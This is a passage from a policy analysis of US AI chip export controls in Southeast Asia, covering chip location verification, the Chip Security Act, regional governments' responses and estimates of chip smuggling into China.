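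Recent events at Nvidia make it harder to rely on the company's own checks. On December 4, Nvidia told regulators that it could not file its quarterly report on time because of material weaknesses in its internal controls. EconoTimes' *NVIDIA Delays 10-Q Filing After Disclosing Material Control Weaknesses* (2026) says that an independent board review is examining undisclosed ties involving senior executives. Dina (2026), in *Nvidia material weaknesses delay its 10-Q as board probe reaches Puri*, quotes the company's finding that "senior management failed to set an appropriate tone". These weaknesses concern financial reporting and don't establish that Nvidia's export checks failed. But those checks depend on the same managers, and on someone being willing to tell them that a large sale should not go ahead.

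Another weakness is that a check can become a formality, as the chip industry's comments on the 2025 factory rule show. Under that rule, a chip factory may need a written assurance from the packaging company about the finished chip before it ships the unfinished one. The Semiconductor Industry Association pointed out that the packager can't accurately describe a finished chip it hasn't received. At best it can repeat what the design says. A Malaysian buyer has much the same problem when a server maker asks it to certify its future customers.

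Nvidia's freeze on shipments suggests that checks by sellers aren't necessarily easier on partners than licensing. A Malaysian hospital that needs a license can at least apply for one. If Nvidia decides that the whole country is too risky for now, the hospital can't apply to anyone and has no official to complain to. But Nvidia imposed the freeze in response to a government rule, so it might have acted differently if the government had never required licenses.

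### Penalties for named offenders

The second substitute is to punish the people and companies that divert chips, by prosecuting them, fining them or adding them to the Entity List. A penalty on one distributor in Singapore doesn't slow down its honest competitors.

In March 2026, the Justice Department charged three people with illegally moving $2.5 billion worth of American servers and AI technology to China, according to an NBC report relayed by the Russian state outlet Sputnik in *美媒：美国多家网络安全公司支持一项旨在防止人工智能芯片走私到中国和其他国家的法案* (2026). If the charges are true, prosecutors can build a very large case without a country license. But the defendants would also have moved the equipment before anyone stopped them, and convicting them would not recover it.

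Penalties deter people who expect to be caught and have something to lose. Dell and Supermicro have a lot to lose, but a shell company with one director and a rented office can close after a single shipment, and its owners can register another. Penalties therefore work much better if investigators can find missing chips quickly, which is the main reason to want chips that report their location.

### How a chip reports its location

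The usual method relies on the time a message takes to travel. A server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a random number over the internet. The chip signs it with a secret key stored in its hardware and sends it back. The signature identifies the chip, and the delay limits how far away it can be, because no signal travels faster than light:

maximum distance = speed of light × round-trip time ÷ 2

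Light covers about 300 kilometers in a millisecond. If a landmark in Singapore gets a chip's answer 4 milliseconds after sending a request, the chip is at most 600 kilometers away. It could be in a data center in Johor but not in Shenzhen, which is about 2,600 kilometers from Singapore, because an answer from there would take at least 17 milliseconds.

A smuggler can't make the chip seem closer than it is without copying the secret key. But a slow answer doesn't establish much about where the chip is. If the network in Johor is congested and the answer takes 30 milliseconds, the chip could be anywhere within 4,500 kilometers of the landmark, which includes Shenzhen. Someone then has to repeat the test, try another landmark, or visit the site.

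Tang and Tran report that early prototypes can locate a chip to within a few hundred miles, which their working group of experts called "coarse but useful". Several members thought that modest spending by the big chipmakers could improve this quickly. Near borders, a check this rough can flag an honest buyer's chip or miss a smuggled one. The Chinese city of Nanning, for example, is only about 200 miles from Hanoi. In Johor, the check might not show whether a chip was in Malaysia, Singapore or Indonesia, although that matters less if the worry is chips reaching China.

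In December 2025, Nvidia announced its own tool, Fleet Intelligence, which customers use to monitor their chips and which can indicate what country the chips are in. In February 2026, Tang and Tran wrote that the location feature seemed to work only on Blackwell-generation chips, such as the B200, which would leave out the H100s in the Johor example. They also noted that Nvidia says the software is not a "kill switch" and can't disable a chip.

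In its November statement, Nvidia said it would require Fleet Intelligence for "neoclouds" (newer cloud companies that mostly rent out AI chips) outside the United States. At the time, the tool covered more than 100,000 data center chips. For comparison, Tang and Tran cite an estimate that the January 2026 policy could let Chinese buyers purchase nearly a million H200s. The requirement should bring more chips under the tool, but as stated it doesn't apply to a front company posing as a manufacturer or a hospital.

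### The Chip Security Act

Some members of Congress want to require such measures. Lawmakers introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a version in March 2026. By mid-November, negotiators were considering adding it to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defense bill, whose final text was due in December.

The Chip Security Act doesn't necessarily require chips to report anything, although its supporters often describe it as a chip-tracking bill. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which summarizes reporting by MIT Technology Review, lists data center inspections, company statements, and location signals as ways to comply. Rehman (2026) explains in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the Commerce Department would choose among the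 methods. If it chose company statements, the act would add little to what sellers already collect.

Rehman, a blogger who admits to having no legal experience, makes two objections that are easy to check against the bill's text. Rehman objects first to the bill's "periodic" audits, because inspections need to be random or at short notice to stop an operator from moving things before the inspectors arrive. Rehman also argues that the deadlines are too long. The department would have up to a year after the act becomes law to require a security mechanism on chips that are exported, reexported or transferred. Chips already in Johor by then would apparently escape the requirement until someone sold them or moved them across a border.

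The text also limits the requirement to techniques that are "feasible and appropriate" on the day the act becomes law. The requirement therefore depends partly on whether tracking is feasible, and the chip industry and one of the bill's cosponsors disagree about that. In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association opposed the bill and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." The cosponsor, Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately, "yeah, of course we can do this." They put nothing in writing, and Newsroom America says Nvidia did not respond to requests to confirm his account.

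Foster's account is plausible because Nvidia had announced Fleet Intelligence three months before the association called tracking untested. But the association may have had a harder task in mind. Fleet Intelligence runs with the customer's cooperation, while an anti-smuggling tool has to work on machines whose owners want to defeat it. Nvidia's willingness to require its own software also doesn't mean it would accept a mechanism that the Commerce Department chooses.

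The bill's supporters disagree about what location reporting is for. Some want fewer licenses, and others want to add location reporting to existing ones. Three companies that develop location technology, GeoComply, Multibeam and Fortaegis, told congressional leaders that better verification would speed up export approvals and increase sales, according to Sputnik. They acknowledged that they would profit from the bill. Foster wants tighter control and plans a stricter bill for 2027.

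### Which kinds of access it would reveal

The bill's test is whether a chip has illegally gone to a "destination of concern". That covers smuggling into China, but it doesn't cover Chinese companies' use of chips that stay in Malaysia.

| How a Chinese company gets computing power | What an inspector would learn from location reports |
|---|---|
| A smuggler ships servers from Johor to Shenzhen and connects them | The chips are too far from Johor |
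| A smuggler ships them and blocks their reports | The chips have gone silent |
| A smuggler drives servers from Hanoi to Nanning | Possibly nothing, because the move is within the margin of error |
| A hidden Chinese subsidiary runs servers in Johor | Nothing unusual |
| A laboratory in Hangzhou rents servers in Johor | Nothing unusual |
| Chinese engineers bring their data to a data center in Malaysia | Nothing unusual |

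A chip that stops reporting is a weaker clue than one that reports the wrong location, because chips also stop reporting when they break or when a bank keeps them off the internet. Still, if 300 of an operator's 2,000 chips stop reporting in the same week, an inspector knows where to go first. Tang and Tran see this as the main value of the technology, since regulators can't visit every data center. It could do more than a license to prevent smuggling out of Malaysia, because a license lets BIS examine the buyer closely before the sale, but not necessarily afterward.

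Tang and Tran describe renting chips as a path of least resistance for Chinese companies. Location reports can't reveal these rentals, because a rented chip can be in Johor, exactly where it is reported to be. But if the November rule pushes some Chinese companies back to smuggling, location reporting would catch more of them.

For rentals, the alternative to licensing is for cloud companies to check their customers. These companies already measure usage for billing and can cut off a customer immediately. But a customer can divide its work among several providers. Some of Tang and Tran's experts thought that if a project could be split across ten clusters, the threshold for scrutiny might have to be ten times lower. Cloud companies would then have to compare payment details and usage patterns across many accounts, most of which belong to innocent researchers and businesses.

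Location reporting also can't replace everything a license does for BIS. A report that a chip is in Thailand is useful only if BIS knows the chip should be in Malaysia, which it learns from the license application. Without an application, sellers would have to tell BIS where each chip was going, much as they must now report shipments to American companies in the five countries. That would be less of a burden than a license, because the sale wouldn't have to wait for BIS's approval, but partners would still be buying under US supervision.

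Foster's planned bill would increase that supervision. It would require a license to operate an advanced chip, and the system would verify the license before the chip could connect. A chip smuggled into Shenzhen might then be worthless, and the United States could worry less about where it sold chips. But a data center in Kuala Lumpur would depend on American approval for as long as it used the chips, and its owner might well prefer to wait a few months for an export license.

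## The position of Southeast Asian governments

Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia, the four Southeast Asian countries on BIS's list, reacted to the November rule with more caution than anger. All four want to keep trading with both the United States and China, and they prefer to act against smugglers under their own laws. None wants to be known as a place where China can get around US chip controls. They differ in what they have promised the United States in writing and in how much they know about the AI chips on their territory.

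### Singapore

Within hours of BIS's announcement on November 16, two Singaporean ministries issued a joint statement calling Singapore a "trusted international business hub". They said they "do not condone" companies using their links with Singapore to get around other countries' laws (Ang, *Singapore defends status as a 'trusted business hub'*, 2026). They also said Singapore would act against those who flout its own laws (AsiaOne, *US chip export control*, 2026).

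The ministries disapprove of companies that break US export rules, but they promise action only against those that break Singapore's. Singapore took this position well before the November rule. In February 2025, a minister told parliament that Singapore enforces multilateral export controls but has no legal duty to enforce another country's unilateral ones. The US chip controls are unilateral, so a trader who violates them doesn't automatically commit a crime in Singapore.

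Singapore's prosecutors therefore need an offense under their own law. That same month they charged three men with fraud, accusing them of misleading server suppliers about who would end up with the machines. *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports* (Garekar, 2026) describes a larger investigation into possible false declarations over server purchases. Fraud charges suit Singapore because a court can decide whether the defendant lied without applying US law. But they don't cover a data center that openly rents servers to a Chinese company, because it hasn't lied to anyone.

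Singapore's Ministry of Home Affairs also complains that the US Justice Department and the FBI did little to help its investigation despite repeated requests, especially about the server maker Supermicro, Garekar reports. The Americans were investigating Supermicro too and may not have wanted to share evidence before using it themselves. Still, threatening countries that "tolerate evasion" is awkward for the United States if it has been slow to help one of them investigate.

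The ministries said they were also discussing "trusted access" for Singapore companies with US officials, but didn't define the phrase. The November rule exempts American cloud companies in Singapore, but not their local competitors, from the country license. Singapore therefore probably wants a way for local companies to be vetted once and then buy without a license for every order. BIS's validated end user status works roughly like that.

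### Malaysia's permit rule

Malaysia acted before the other governments in the region. Since July 14, 2025, it has required companies to get a Strategic Trade Permit to export high-performance AI chips of US origin or move them through the country. The Ministry of Investment, Trade and Industry (MITI) introduced the requirement in the same month that the press reported on the US draft for Malaysia and Thailand. According to the law firm Baker Botts, the ministry relied on the "catch-all" provision of the Strategic Trade Act 2010, which lets the government control goods that aren't on its published list of sensitive items.

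The permit gives Malaysia its own grounds for stopping a smuggler. If the Johor operator tried to send its 2,000 H100s to Shenzhen without a permit, Malaysian customs could act without waiting for the United States to accuse anyone. (The reference to US origin is slightly odd, since most of Nvidia's chips come from factories in Taiwan. Malaysia presumably means chips under US export controls.)

But the permit applies only to chips that leave Malaysia or pass through it. A company doesn't need one to import chips, sell them to another Malaysian company, or rent them to a laboratory in Hangzhou. The permit requirement also wouldn't have stopped the Chinese engineers who carried their data to Malaysia, because the chips they used stayed in the country.

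The permit also gave Malaysia no record of the chips entering the country, which became a problem when it had to look for missing ones. On November 13, 2026, MITI said it was checking with customs whether companies had reexported chips from Malaysia and, if so, whether legally. Five days later the minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said Malaysia wanted the United States to explain the new license requirement and the rules on data center services to third parties. He planned to notify all 117 approved data center projects once the United States officially communicated its requirements, according to Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026).

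### "Give us a list"

On December 1, Johari told parliament that Malaysia couldn't enforce the US rules "if we don't even know who are importing these chips". He had asked the United States for the importers' names. The News International's *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia AI chip importers list* (2026) reports that Malaysian regulators and customs officers lack complete records of Nvidia's data center customers in the country.

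Importers have to identify themselves to customs, but customs forms classify goods by tariff code, and a server full of H100s can fall under the same code as an ordinary one. An officer searching the records for AI chips usually couldn't tell which servers contained them.

The United States may not have a complete list either. Before November 19, BIS received no license applications for sales to ordinary Malaysian companies. Nvidia and the server makers know their direct customers but may not know whom a distributor sold to. BIS will learn more from the new applications and monthly reports, so the license requirement, which Malaysia dislikes, could give Johari the list he wants if BIS agrees to share it.

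US law protects licensing information mainly against public disclosure, so BIS might be able to share names with Malaysian officials in confidence. But The News International says that Malaysia would use the list to track shipments in a public registry. American exporters would probably object, because the registry would show competitors who their customers are.

Malaysia could collect some of the names itself. It has already told the 117 projects not to do business with seven companies in the Megaspeed group that the United States blacklisted in November. (The News International describes this both as a request and as an order.) If Malaysia can tell data centers whom to avoid, it can probably also require them to report how many AI chips they have and who owns them. That requirement would cover only the operators Malaysia knows about, so it would miss a front company with a rented warehouse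 and no approved project. Johari's complaint is fair for companies like that.

### What a government can enforce without customer data

A blacklist requires the least information to enforce. Malaysian officials can give a data center the names of seven blacklisted companies and later check its contracts for them, but the owners of those companies can avoid the list by registering a new company.

An export permit is hard to enforce because an inspector has to know which crate to open. Malaysia's ports and airports handle far more electronics than officers could inspect by hand, and a smuggler can describe AI servers as something else. A list of importers would help. If an importer had brought in 250 servers, an inspector could visit its data center and count them.

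Rentals are the hardest to control. To apply the American limit of 12 million TPP, a Malaysian regulator would need to know every large customer of every data center, the customers behind any resellers, and the ultimate parent of each. Gerald Mako's Fulcrum analysis, *The US-China AI Chip War*, points out that Chinese technology companies often have several layers of holding companies in places like the British Virgin Islands, the Cayman Islands and Hong Kong, and that these structures change frequently. Regulators and data center operators in the region often can't get reliable, current ownership records.

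Mako concludes that many of these governments lack the capacity to check, not the political will. Johari's request fits that explanation, but will and capacity are hard to separate. Malaysia knew from early 2025 that the United States wanted it to monitor incoming Nvidia chips closely. It wrote a rule for outgoing chips within months, but at the end of 2026 it still had no full record of incoming ones. Malaysia may have found a full record too hard to set up, or it may not have wanted to burden an industry it was trying to attract.

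### What Anwar accepts and refuses

The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim told parliament on December 1 that he would accept a US condition under which American companies may export the chips they make in Malaysia only to the United States. He would not accept the same restriction on companies from other countries, or any condition that stops Chinese companies from investing in Malaysia and making chips for their own market. If China imposed a similar condition on its own companies, he said, that would be a matter for them. He had put this position to President Trump at a recent meeting in Manila, and to Secretary of State Marco Rubio and Trade Representative Jamieson Greer.

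BIS's November rule restricts AI chips going *to* Malaysia, but the condition Anwar accepted concerns chips coming *from* Malaysia. He may have been describing a separate American demand in the trade negotiations, which he mentioned several times, or he may have confused the two issues. If he meant the condition literally, it would be a large concession, since American companies package and test chips in Malaysia for customers in many countries. But it would do almost nothing about Chinese companies renting Nvidia servers in Johor.

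Anwar's general principle is that an investor's home government can set conditions for that investor but not for everyone else. His analogy was a Saudi company that invests in Malaysian oil and wants the oil sent to Saudi Arabia for processing. On this view, the United States can decide whom Nvidia sells to, but it can't expect Malaysia to keep out a Chinese chipmaker. The principle doesn't settle what should happen when a Malaysian operator rents American chips to a Chinese company, because all three countries could claim a say.

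### Thailand and Indonesia

Thailand sounded the most accommodating. Its vice minister for commerce, Kirida Bhaopichitr, told CNBC that the government was "prepared" for the rule and didn't want Thailand to become a hub for moving American goods on to China. Ang reports that she promised closer scrutiny of the companies involved, especially data centers. The government had reason to be prepared, because in May US authorities had flagged a Bangkok company with ties to Thailand's national AI program over alleged diversion.

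It is less clear which law Thai officials would use. The country's main export control law, from 2019, covers goods connected with weapons of mass destruction. Officials could try to apply it to a shipment for a Chinese weapons laboratory, but it would be much harder to apply to one for a commercial AI company. Closer scrutiny may therefore mean attaching conditions to investment approvals, or just asking more questions.

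Indonesia said it was reviewing the rule and asking industry how it might affect operations and investment, including in data centers. Earlier in the year, Indonesian officials had already raided the office of Megaspeed's Indonesian subsidiary at the FBI's request. A standing system for restricting business with everyone on a foreign blacklist requires much more new law than a raid on a named company. According to the law firm Rajah & Tann Asia's *Understanding the New U.S.–Indonesia Trade Agreement and What It Means for Businesses*, Indonesia has had no formal sanctions regime of that kind.

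### The alignment clauses

Malaysia and Indonesia have agreed on paper to align with US export controls, in trade agreements meant mainly to limit US tariffs. Malaysia signed its agreement on October 26, 2025, and the presidents of the United States and Indonesia finished theirs in February 2026. The table compares the relevant terms, using the texts in MITI's *Agreement on Reciprocal Trade (ART)* and WTI's treaty database entry *Indonesia* (2026).

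| Subject | Malaysia | Indonesia |
|---|---|---|
| US export controls | Align with "all unilateral export controls in force" | Align with US export controls |
| Companies on US blacklists | Cooperate with a view to restricting business with them | Same |
| Screening of foreign investment | "Explore" a mechanism | Establish and apply one |
| Reward for cooperation | The US "may" take it into account in its export controls | Same |
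| Start | 60 days after both sides certify that their legal steps are complete | 90 days after |
| Exit | 180 days' notice | 30 days' notice |

Both countries also promise that their companies will not "backfill" US controls by selling buyers what American companies aren't allowed to sell them.

Malaysia's government has played down the alignment clause. MITI's *Frequently Asked Questions About the Malaysia–USA’s Agreement on Reciprocal Trade* (2025) says the clause merely provides for cooperation on sensitive goods and leaves decisions to Malaysian law. The US trade office (USTR) uses similarly mild language in *The United States and Malaysia Reach an Agreement on Reciprocal Trade*, which refers to "cooperating on export controls and investment security".

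The text is stricter than either description. The paragraph on blacklists commits Malaysia only to cooperate, in a manner consistent with its own laws, but the paragraph on export controls says that Malaysia "shall" align with them "through its domestic regulatory process". That wording lets Malaysia choose the legal instrument, but it is hard to read as permission not to align. The clause also doesn't say whether "in force" means the controls that existed in October 2025 or whatever BIS adopts later. If it includes later controls, it would cover the November rule.

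Indonesia's government described its agreement as purely about trade. The presidential secretariat's statement, Setkab's *Indonesia, US Reach Agreement on Reciprocal Trade*, said the United States had dropped articles on nuclear reactors, the South China Sea, and defense and border security. Energy Connects' *Trump, Prabowo Finish Trade Deal Slashing Tariff Rate to 19%* reported at the time that the export control clause remained. Indonesia's promise to screen foreign investment is also firmer than Malaysia's.

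By the latest accounts, neither agreement is in force. The Star's *Malaysia-US trade rises 10.1% despite unratified pact, Johari tells Parliament* (2026) described Malaysia's as unratified on June 23. Ariesta's *Tarif Resiprokal RI-AS Ditargetkan Selesai Tahun Ini, Kerja Paksa Kena 10 Persen* (2026) reported that in August Indonesia's economics minister hoped to complete the deal by the end of the year. Antara News' *Indonesia eyes stronger US trade ties through reciprocal trade deal* (2026) still called it "proposed" on October 7. Indonesia's government has to consult parliament. The law firm DFDL's *US Indonesia Trade Deal* describes the agreement as "live but contested", partly because it imposes many more obligations on Indonesia than on the United States.

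Thailand and the United States announced a framework for a similar agreement in October 2025. It only set out what the two sides want the agreement to contain, so it didn't bind Thailand to align with anything. Singapore has had a free trade agreement with the United States since 2004, almost two decades before the first AI chip controls.

Malaysia's instruction to avoid the Megaspeed companies is close to what the blacklist paragraph would require. The agreement hasn't taken effect yet, so Malaysia is doing this by choice and the United States can't accuse it of a breach.

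### What alignment has bought so far

Malaysia's experience is the best available test of whether the United States rewards cooperation, and so far the results aren't encouraging. Malaysia introduced its permit in July 2025 and signed the trade agreement that October. BIS still put Malaysia on the list in November 2026, alongside Brazil and Indonesia, and gave no criteria for removal.

Malaysia may also face a higher US tariff than the 19 percent it agreed to. In November 2025, MITI warned that without the agreement, Malaysia's exports would face a tariff of 24 percent or more. A year later, Johari said the total could reach 28 percent, according to The Star's *US tariff on Malaysian goods could reach 28%* (2026), by combining an existing 10 percent tariff over forced labor with a possible 18 percent for excess production capacity. To keep its promise of 19 percent, the United States would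 have to hold the second tariff to 9 percent, but it has told Malaysia to expect between 18 and 25 percent, as Free Malaysia Today's *Kadar tarif* (2026) reports.

Johari argues that Malaysia should keep the benefit of having signed early, and has until the end of March 2027 to make that case, according to Malaysiakini's *'You promised us 19pct'* (2026). The argument is fair politically but weak legally, because the agreement lets either side impose extra tariffs to remedy unfair trade practices or protect its security. The United States could therefore raise tariffs above 19 percent even after ratification.

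Malaysia's cooperation may still have been worthwhile. The United States might have treated Malaysia more harshly without it, and might reward Malaysia once the agreement takes effect. Malaysia also has a lot of trade to protect. The Star's *Malaysia-US trade rises despite additional tariffs, says Johari* (2026) reports that its trade with the United States reached RM378.7 billion in the first nine months of 2026, more than in all of 2024. But a Thai or Indonesian official deciding how much to spend on chip inspectors will have noticed how little Malaysia has received for its cooperation.

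### What they would give up

The most obvious risk of aligning with the United States is losing Chinese investment. Mako warns that governments that go too far in complying with US demands could alienate Beijing and lose a major source of capital for digital infrastructure. Governments that take Chinese investment without safeguards, however, risk losing access to American technology. In November 2025, China's commerce ministry told Malaysia that it had serious concerns about the US-Malaysia trade agreement.

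Alignment would also tie a country's regulations to rules that BIS changes often. If Malaysia had copied the AI Diffusion Rule into its own law in early 2025, it would have had a copy of a rule that BIS abandoned within months, and lawyers could have argued about whether the original was still "in force".

Even a stable US rule can be hard for another government to defend at home. A Malaysian minister who aligned with BIS's current policy on H200s would have to explain why a Chinese investor can't have the chips in Malaysia when the United States might let it buy them in China.

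Malaysia could avoid some of this by requiring every data center to report its chips, owners and large customers, regardless of nationality. Officials could then investigate smuggling without adopting the American list of Chinese companies. Operators would object to the paperwork, and some customers, not all of them Chinese, would move to a neighboring country with looser reporting rules. Mako recommends that the region's governments coordinate their export controls so that outside powers can't play them off against each other. Coordination would also make it harder for data center customers to do the same.

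## How AI chips in Southeast Asia reach Chinese companies, and how many

Malaysia's trade minister says officials there don't know who imports AI chips, and the US government hasn't published a count of the chips that reach Chinese companies through the region. That makes it hard to choose among license designs. If most of the chips end up inside China, inspections and location reports should help a lot. But if Chinese companies mostly buy or rent chips that stay in Johor, inspectors would find every chip where it should be, so rules on owners and users would matter more.

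### Smuggling, subsidiaries and rentals

Chinese companies can get restricted chips, or the use of them, through Southeast Asia in three ways. One is smuggling, which means shipping the chips on to China, Hong Kong or Macau without a license. This breaks US law no matter who first bought the chips.

A Chinese company can also have a foreign subsidiary buy the chips and run them abroad. Engineers in Hangzhou could then log in to machines their company owns in Malaysia. The United States has required a license for such sales since 2023, although exporters had reason to doubt that BIS was enforcing it between May 2025 and May 2026.

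In a rental, a non-Chinese company owns the chips and sells computing time on them. BIS first restricted large rentals in November 2026. They were legal before then, on the common reading of the older rules.

The same chip can pass through more than one of these channels. A subsidiary might buy 5,000 chips, run most of them in Johor and ship the rest to Shenzhen. Adding estimates of smuggling to estimates of subsidiaries' purchases could therefore count some chips twice.

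Evidence that a Chinese company used a restricted chip often doesn't show how it got the chip. Outlook India's *Nvidia's Blackwell Chips Found In Chinese AI Models* (2026) reports that in November 2026 researchers found signs of Blackwell chips in Chinese AI models. Blackwell chips such as the B200 are too powerful for the neutral review that BIS has offered on sales to China since January, so a direct, licensed sale is unlikely. But the developers could have used smuggled chips in China, their own chips in Malaysia, or someone else's chips in either place.

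### How researchers estimate smuggling

Most discussions start from a 2025 paper that Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist wrote for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. They estimated that smugglers moved between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median of about 140,000. They used a probabilistic model that extrapolates from known cases. At the median, smuggled chips supplied about 10 percent of the computing power China acquired that year for training AI models, with a range of 1 to 40 percent.

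A newer estimate is larger, partly because it covers two years. *Diversion and resale* (2026), from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing power, gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one H100, so a B200 counts as more than two. The median would be about a third of all the AI computing power in China. The estimate covers every route into the country, and there is no comparable estimate for Southeast Asia alone.

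Epoch AI estimated chip smuggling from both the export side and the import side. For the export side, it added up the publicly alleged cases from 2024 and 2025, which total about 282,000 H100-equivalents. It reduced this total because some allegations may be false and some of the chips may never have reached China, then scaled it up to account for undetected smuggling. Its central guess is that about a quarter of smuggling has been detected, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud.

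That guess does a lot of the work. Suppose 150,000 H100-equivalents from the listed cases really arrived in China. If investigators and journalists have found a quarter of all smuggling, the true total is 600,000. If they have found a tenth, it is 1.5 million, and if they have found 80 percent, it is less than 190,000. Epoch AI considers all of these rates possible. (Its text gives 80 percent as the top of the range, while a footnote gives 60.)

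On the Chinese side, Epoch AI multiplied the number of vendors selling smuggled chips by how many each sells. For 2024 it assumed 38 to 150 vendors, each selling about 200 to 12,000 chips a year. It based these figures on reporters' interviews and market listings. It then raised the total to include chips that buyers import without a vendor.

The export-side method gives a median of 530,000 H100-equivalents and the vendor method gives 700,000. The similarity is only somewhat reassuring, because the vendor method's range of 230,000 to 2.3 million is wide enough to include almost any plausible result from the export-side method. The two methods also aren't fully independent, because they use the same journalists' reports in a few cases.

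Aqib Zakaria, an analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk, made a third estimate. The table uses Epoch AI's comparison of all three, with 90 percent ranges in parentheses.

| Estimate | Period | Chips | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 136,000 (17,000–772,000) | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) |
| ChinaTalk | Through 2025 | 378,000 (191,000–1.0 million) | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) |
| Epoch AI | Through 2025 | 466,000 (211,000–1.1 million) | 663,000 (294,000–1.6 million) |

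The three estimates are not fully independent. Zakaria started from the CNAS figure for 2024, and Epoch AI took its vendor numbers for that year from CNAS. If CNAS misjudged how many chips a typical vendor sells, all three estimates are probably off in the same direction.

Two cases make up almost 90 percent of the total in Epoch AI's list, the Supermicro prosecution (about 141,000 H100-equivalents) and Megaspeed (about 111,000). Neither case has been through a trial, and the evidence about Megaspeed is that a count found fewer chips than expected. Without Megaspeed, the total would fall to about 171,000.

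A count of documented shipments gives far smaller numbers. C4ADS (2026), a Washington research organization that works from public records, found 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips, worth about $13.4 million in total, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. It also found that Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted chips, for $1.7 million, between July 2025 and January 2026.

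C4ADS believes its findings "almost certainly understate" the trade. This is plausible, because it could count only chips named in the records and would miss a server that a smuggler had listed as something else. The records are good evidence that the route exists, but they can't be used to reliably estimate how much goes through it.

Smugglers probably moved several hundred thousand H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. The public evidence doesn't support much more precision, so it would be a mistake to set a license threshold as if 660,000 were a measurement.

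### The 366 percent rise and other customs figures

The most quoted customs figure for AI chip shipments to Malaysia, a 366 percent rise, measures exports of computer systems rather than AI chips. Tom's Hardware's *Massive 366% chip shipment surge to Malaysia* took it from Taiwan's trade statistics, in which those exports rose from $402 million in March 2024 to $1.87 billion in March 2025.

The trade category includes laptops, tablets and ordinary servers as well as AI servers, and Taiwan's public database doesn't separate them. Most of the increase probably came from AI servers, because Malaysian demand for laptops is unlikely to have risen so suddenly. If the whole $1.87 billion had been spent on H100s at about $25,000 each, a price that fits one of the cases on Epoch AI's list, it would have bought about 75,000 of them, so that is an upper limit for the month.

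March 2025 was also unusual because exporters had until May 15 to comply with the AI Diffusion Rule, so legitimate Malaysian buyers had as much reason as smugglers to hurry. The comparison starts from only $402 million, which would buy about 16,000 H100s at the same price, so orders for a few large data centers could account for most of the rise.

Even a perfect count of AI servers entering Malaysia wouldn't show who owned them, who used them or whether they stayed there. In April 2025, Tom's Hardware discussed the 366 percent rise as a possible sign of smuggling. In June 2026, the same site suggested that purchases by Chinese subsidiaries could explain it. Either could be right, but American cloud companies filling their data centers in Johor could also explain the rise.

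*Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, by Juniewicz, compares the two countries' records of server shipments from Malaysia to China in 2024 and 2025. China recorded $3.8 billion in imports, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion in exports.

Smuggling would leave this kind of gap, because a smuggler has to deceive customs officers in Malaysia but has less reason to do so in China, where selling chips under US export controls is not a crime. At the prices in the Supermicro case, the missing $3.2 billion would buy about 180,000 H100-equivalents, a little over a quarter of Epoch AI's median estimate for all routes. The number would be lower if the Chinese figures include a smuggler's markup, which Epoch AI says can raise prices by half or even double them.

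Such gaps can also have innocent causes. Customs services often record imports under the country that made the goods, but exports under the next country the goods go to. China could therefore record a server assembled in Penang and sold through a Singapore warehouse as an import from Malaysia, while Malaysia records it as an export to Singapore. Many servers also contain no restricted chips. Juniewicz says only that the data are "consistent with" smuggling, which is about the strongest claim they support.

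Epoch AI has since used customs records to estimate where the world's AI computing power has ended up. Its *Geopolitics of AI* puts China's share since 2022 at about 10 percent, including the chips China makes itself, and the US share at 72 percent. This fits the smuggling estimate reasonably well, since smuggled chips amounting to 3 percent of the world total would be about a third of China's share. But the estimate assigns computing power to the country where the machines are, so a server in Johor counts as Malaysian even if a company in Hangzhou rents it all year.

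### Chips bought by Chinese subsidiaries

There is much less evidence on subsidiaries. When BIS said in May 2026 that it was enforcing the license requirement for them, Tom's Hardware's *US closes loophole that allowed Chinese-owned subsidiaries located outside China* reported that these subsidiaries might already have bought hundreds of thousands of AI chips. The number came from one unnamed source quoted by the South China Morning Post, a Hong Kong newspaper, with no published method or range.

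It is unclear whether the source's figure of 200,000 counts chips or servers. The headline refers to chips, but the article gives the number while discussing how many servers Chinese companies had bought. A common AI server holds eight chips, so the two readings differ by a factor of eight. The chip reading seems more realistic, since 200,000 chips at $25,000 each would cost $5 billion, while the chips in 200,000 full servers would cost $40 billion.

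Five billion dollars is plausible, because Malaysia would have spent more than that on Taiwanese computer systems in three months at the pace of March 2025. But the trade data would be equally consistent with subsidiaries buying a tenth as many chips. FDD, which wanted Congress to investigate, wrote only of an "untold number" and noted that orders to Southeast Asia had surged.

Chinese companies have almost certainly been expanding in Southeast Asia. *SE Asian Data Center Boom to Likely Cool as Nvidia Tightens Supply*, an article from the Chinese business news service Yicai Global, reports that Chinese internet companies have spent the past two years building data centers there. But a company that builds a data center doesn't necessarily own the chips in it, and some of those chips may be Chinese-made or too weak to need a license.

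Sellers often can't tell who will end up with the chips. Ho (2026), in *Middlemen emerge as ASEAN's No. 2 AI compute buyers*, reports that middlemen have become the second-largest buyers of AI computing in Southeast Asia. Small buyers in any industry rely on distributors, so a middleman isn't necessarily a front. But a count based on the first buyer's name would miss every subsidiary that bought through a middleman.

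Joint ventures are harder still to classify. Pacific Forum, a foreign policy institute in Honolulu, describes a large Malaysian data center that the local company YTL and the Chinese company GDS developed together. It uses Nvidia Blackwell servers and has served customers such as Sea, a Singaporean company with some Chinese ownership. Pacific Forum offers this as evidence of diversion and leaking computing power, but a joint venture serving a Singaporean customer from Malaysia doesn't by itself show diversion. Whether the chips needed a license would depend on the buyer and its ultimate parent.

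### A rental in Malaysia

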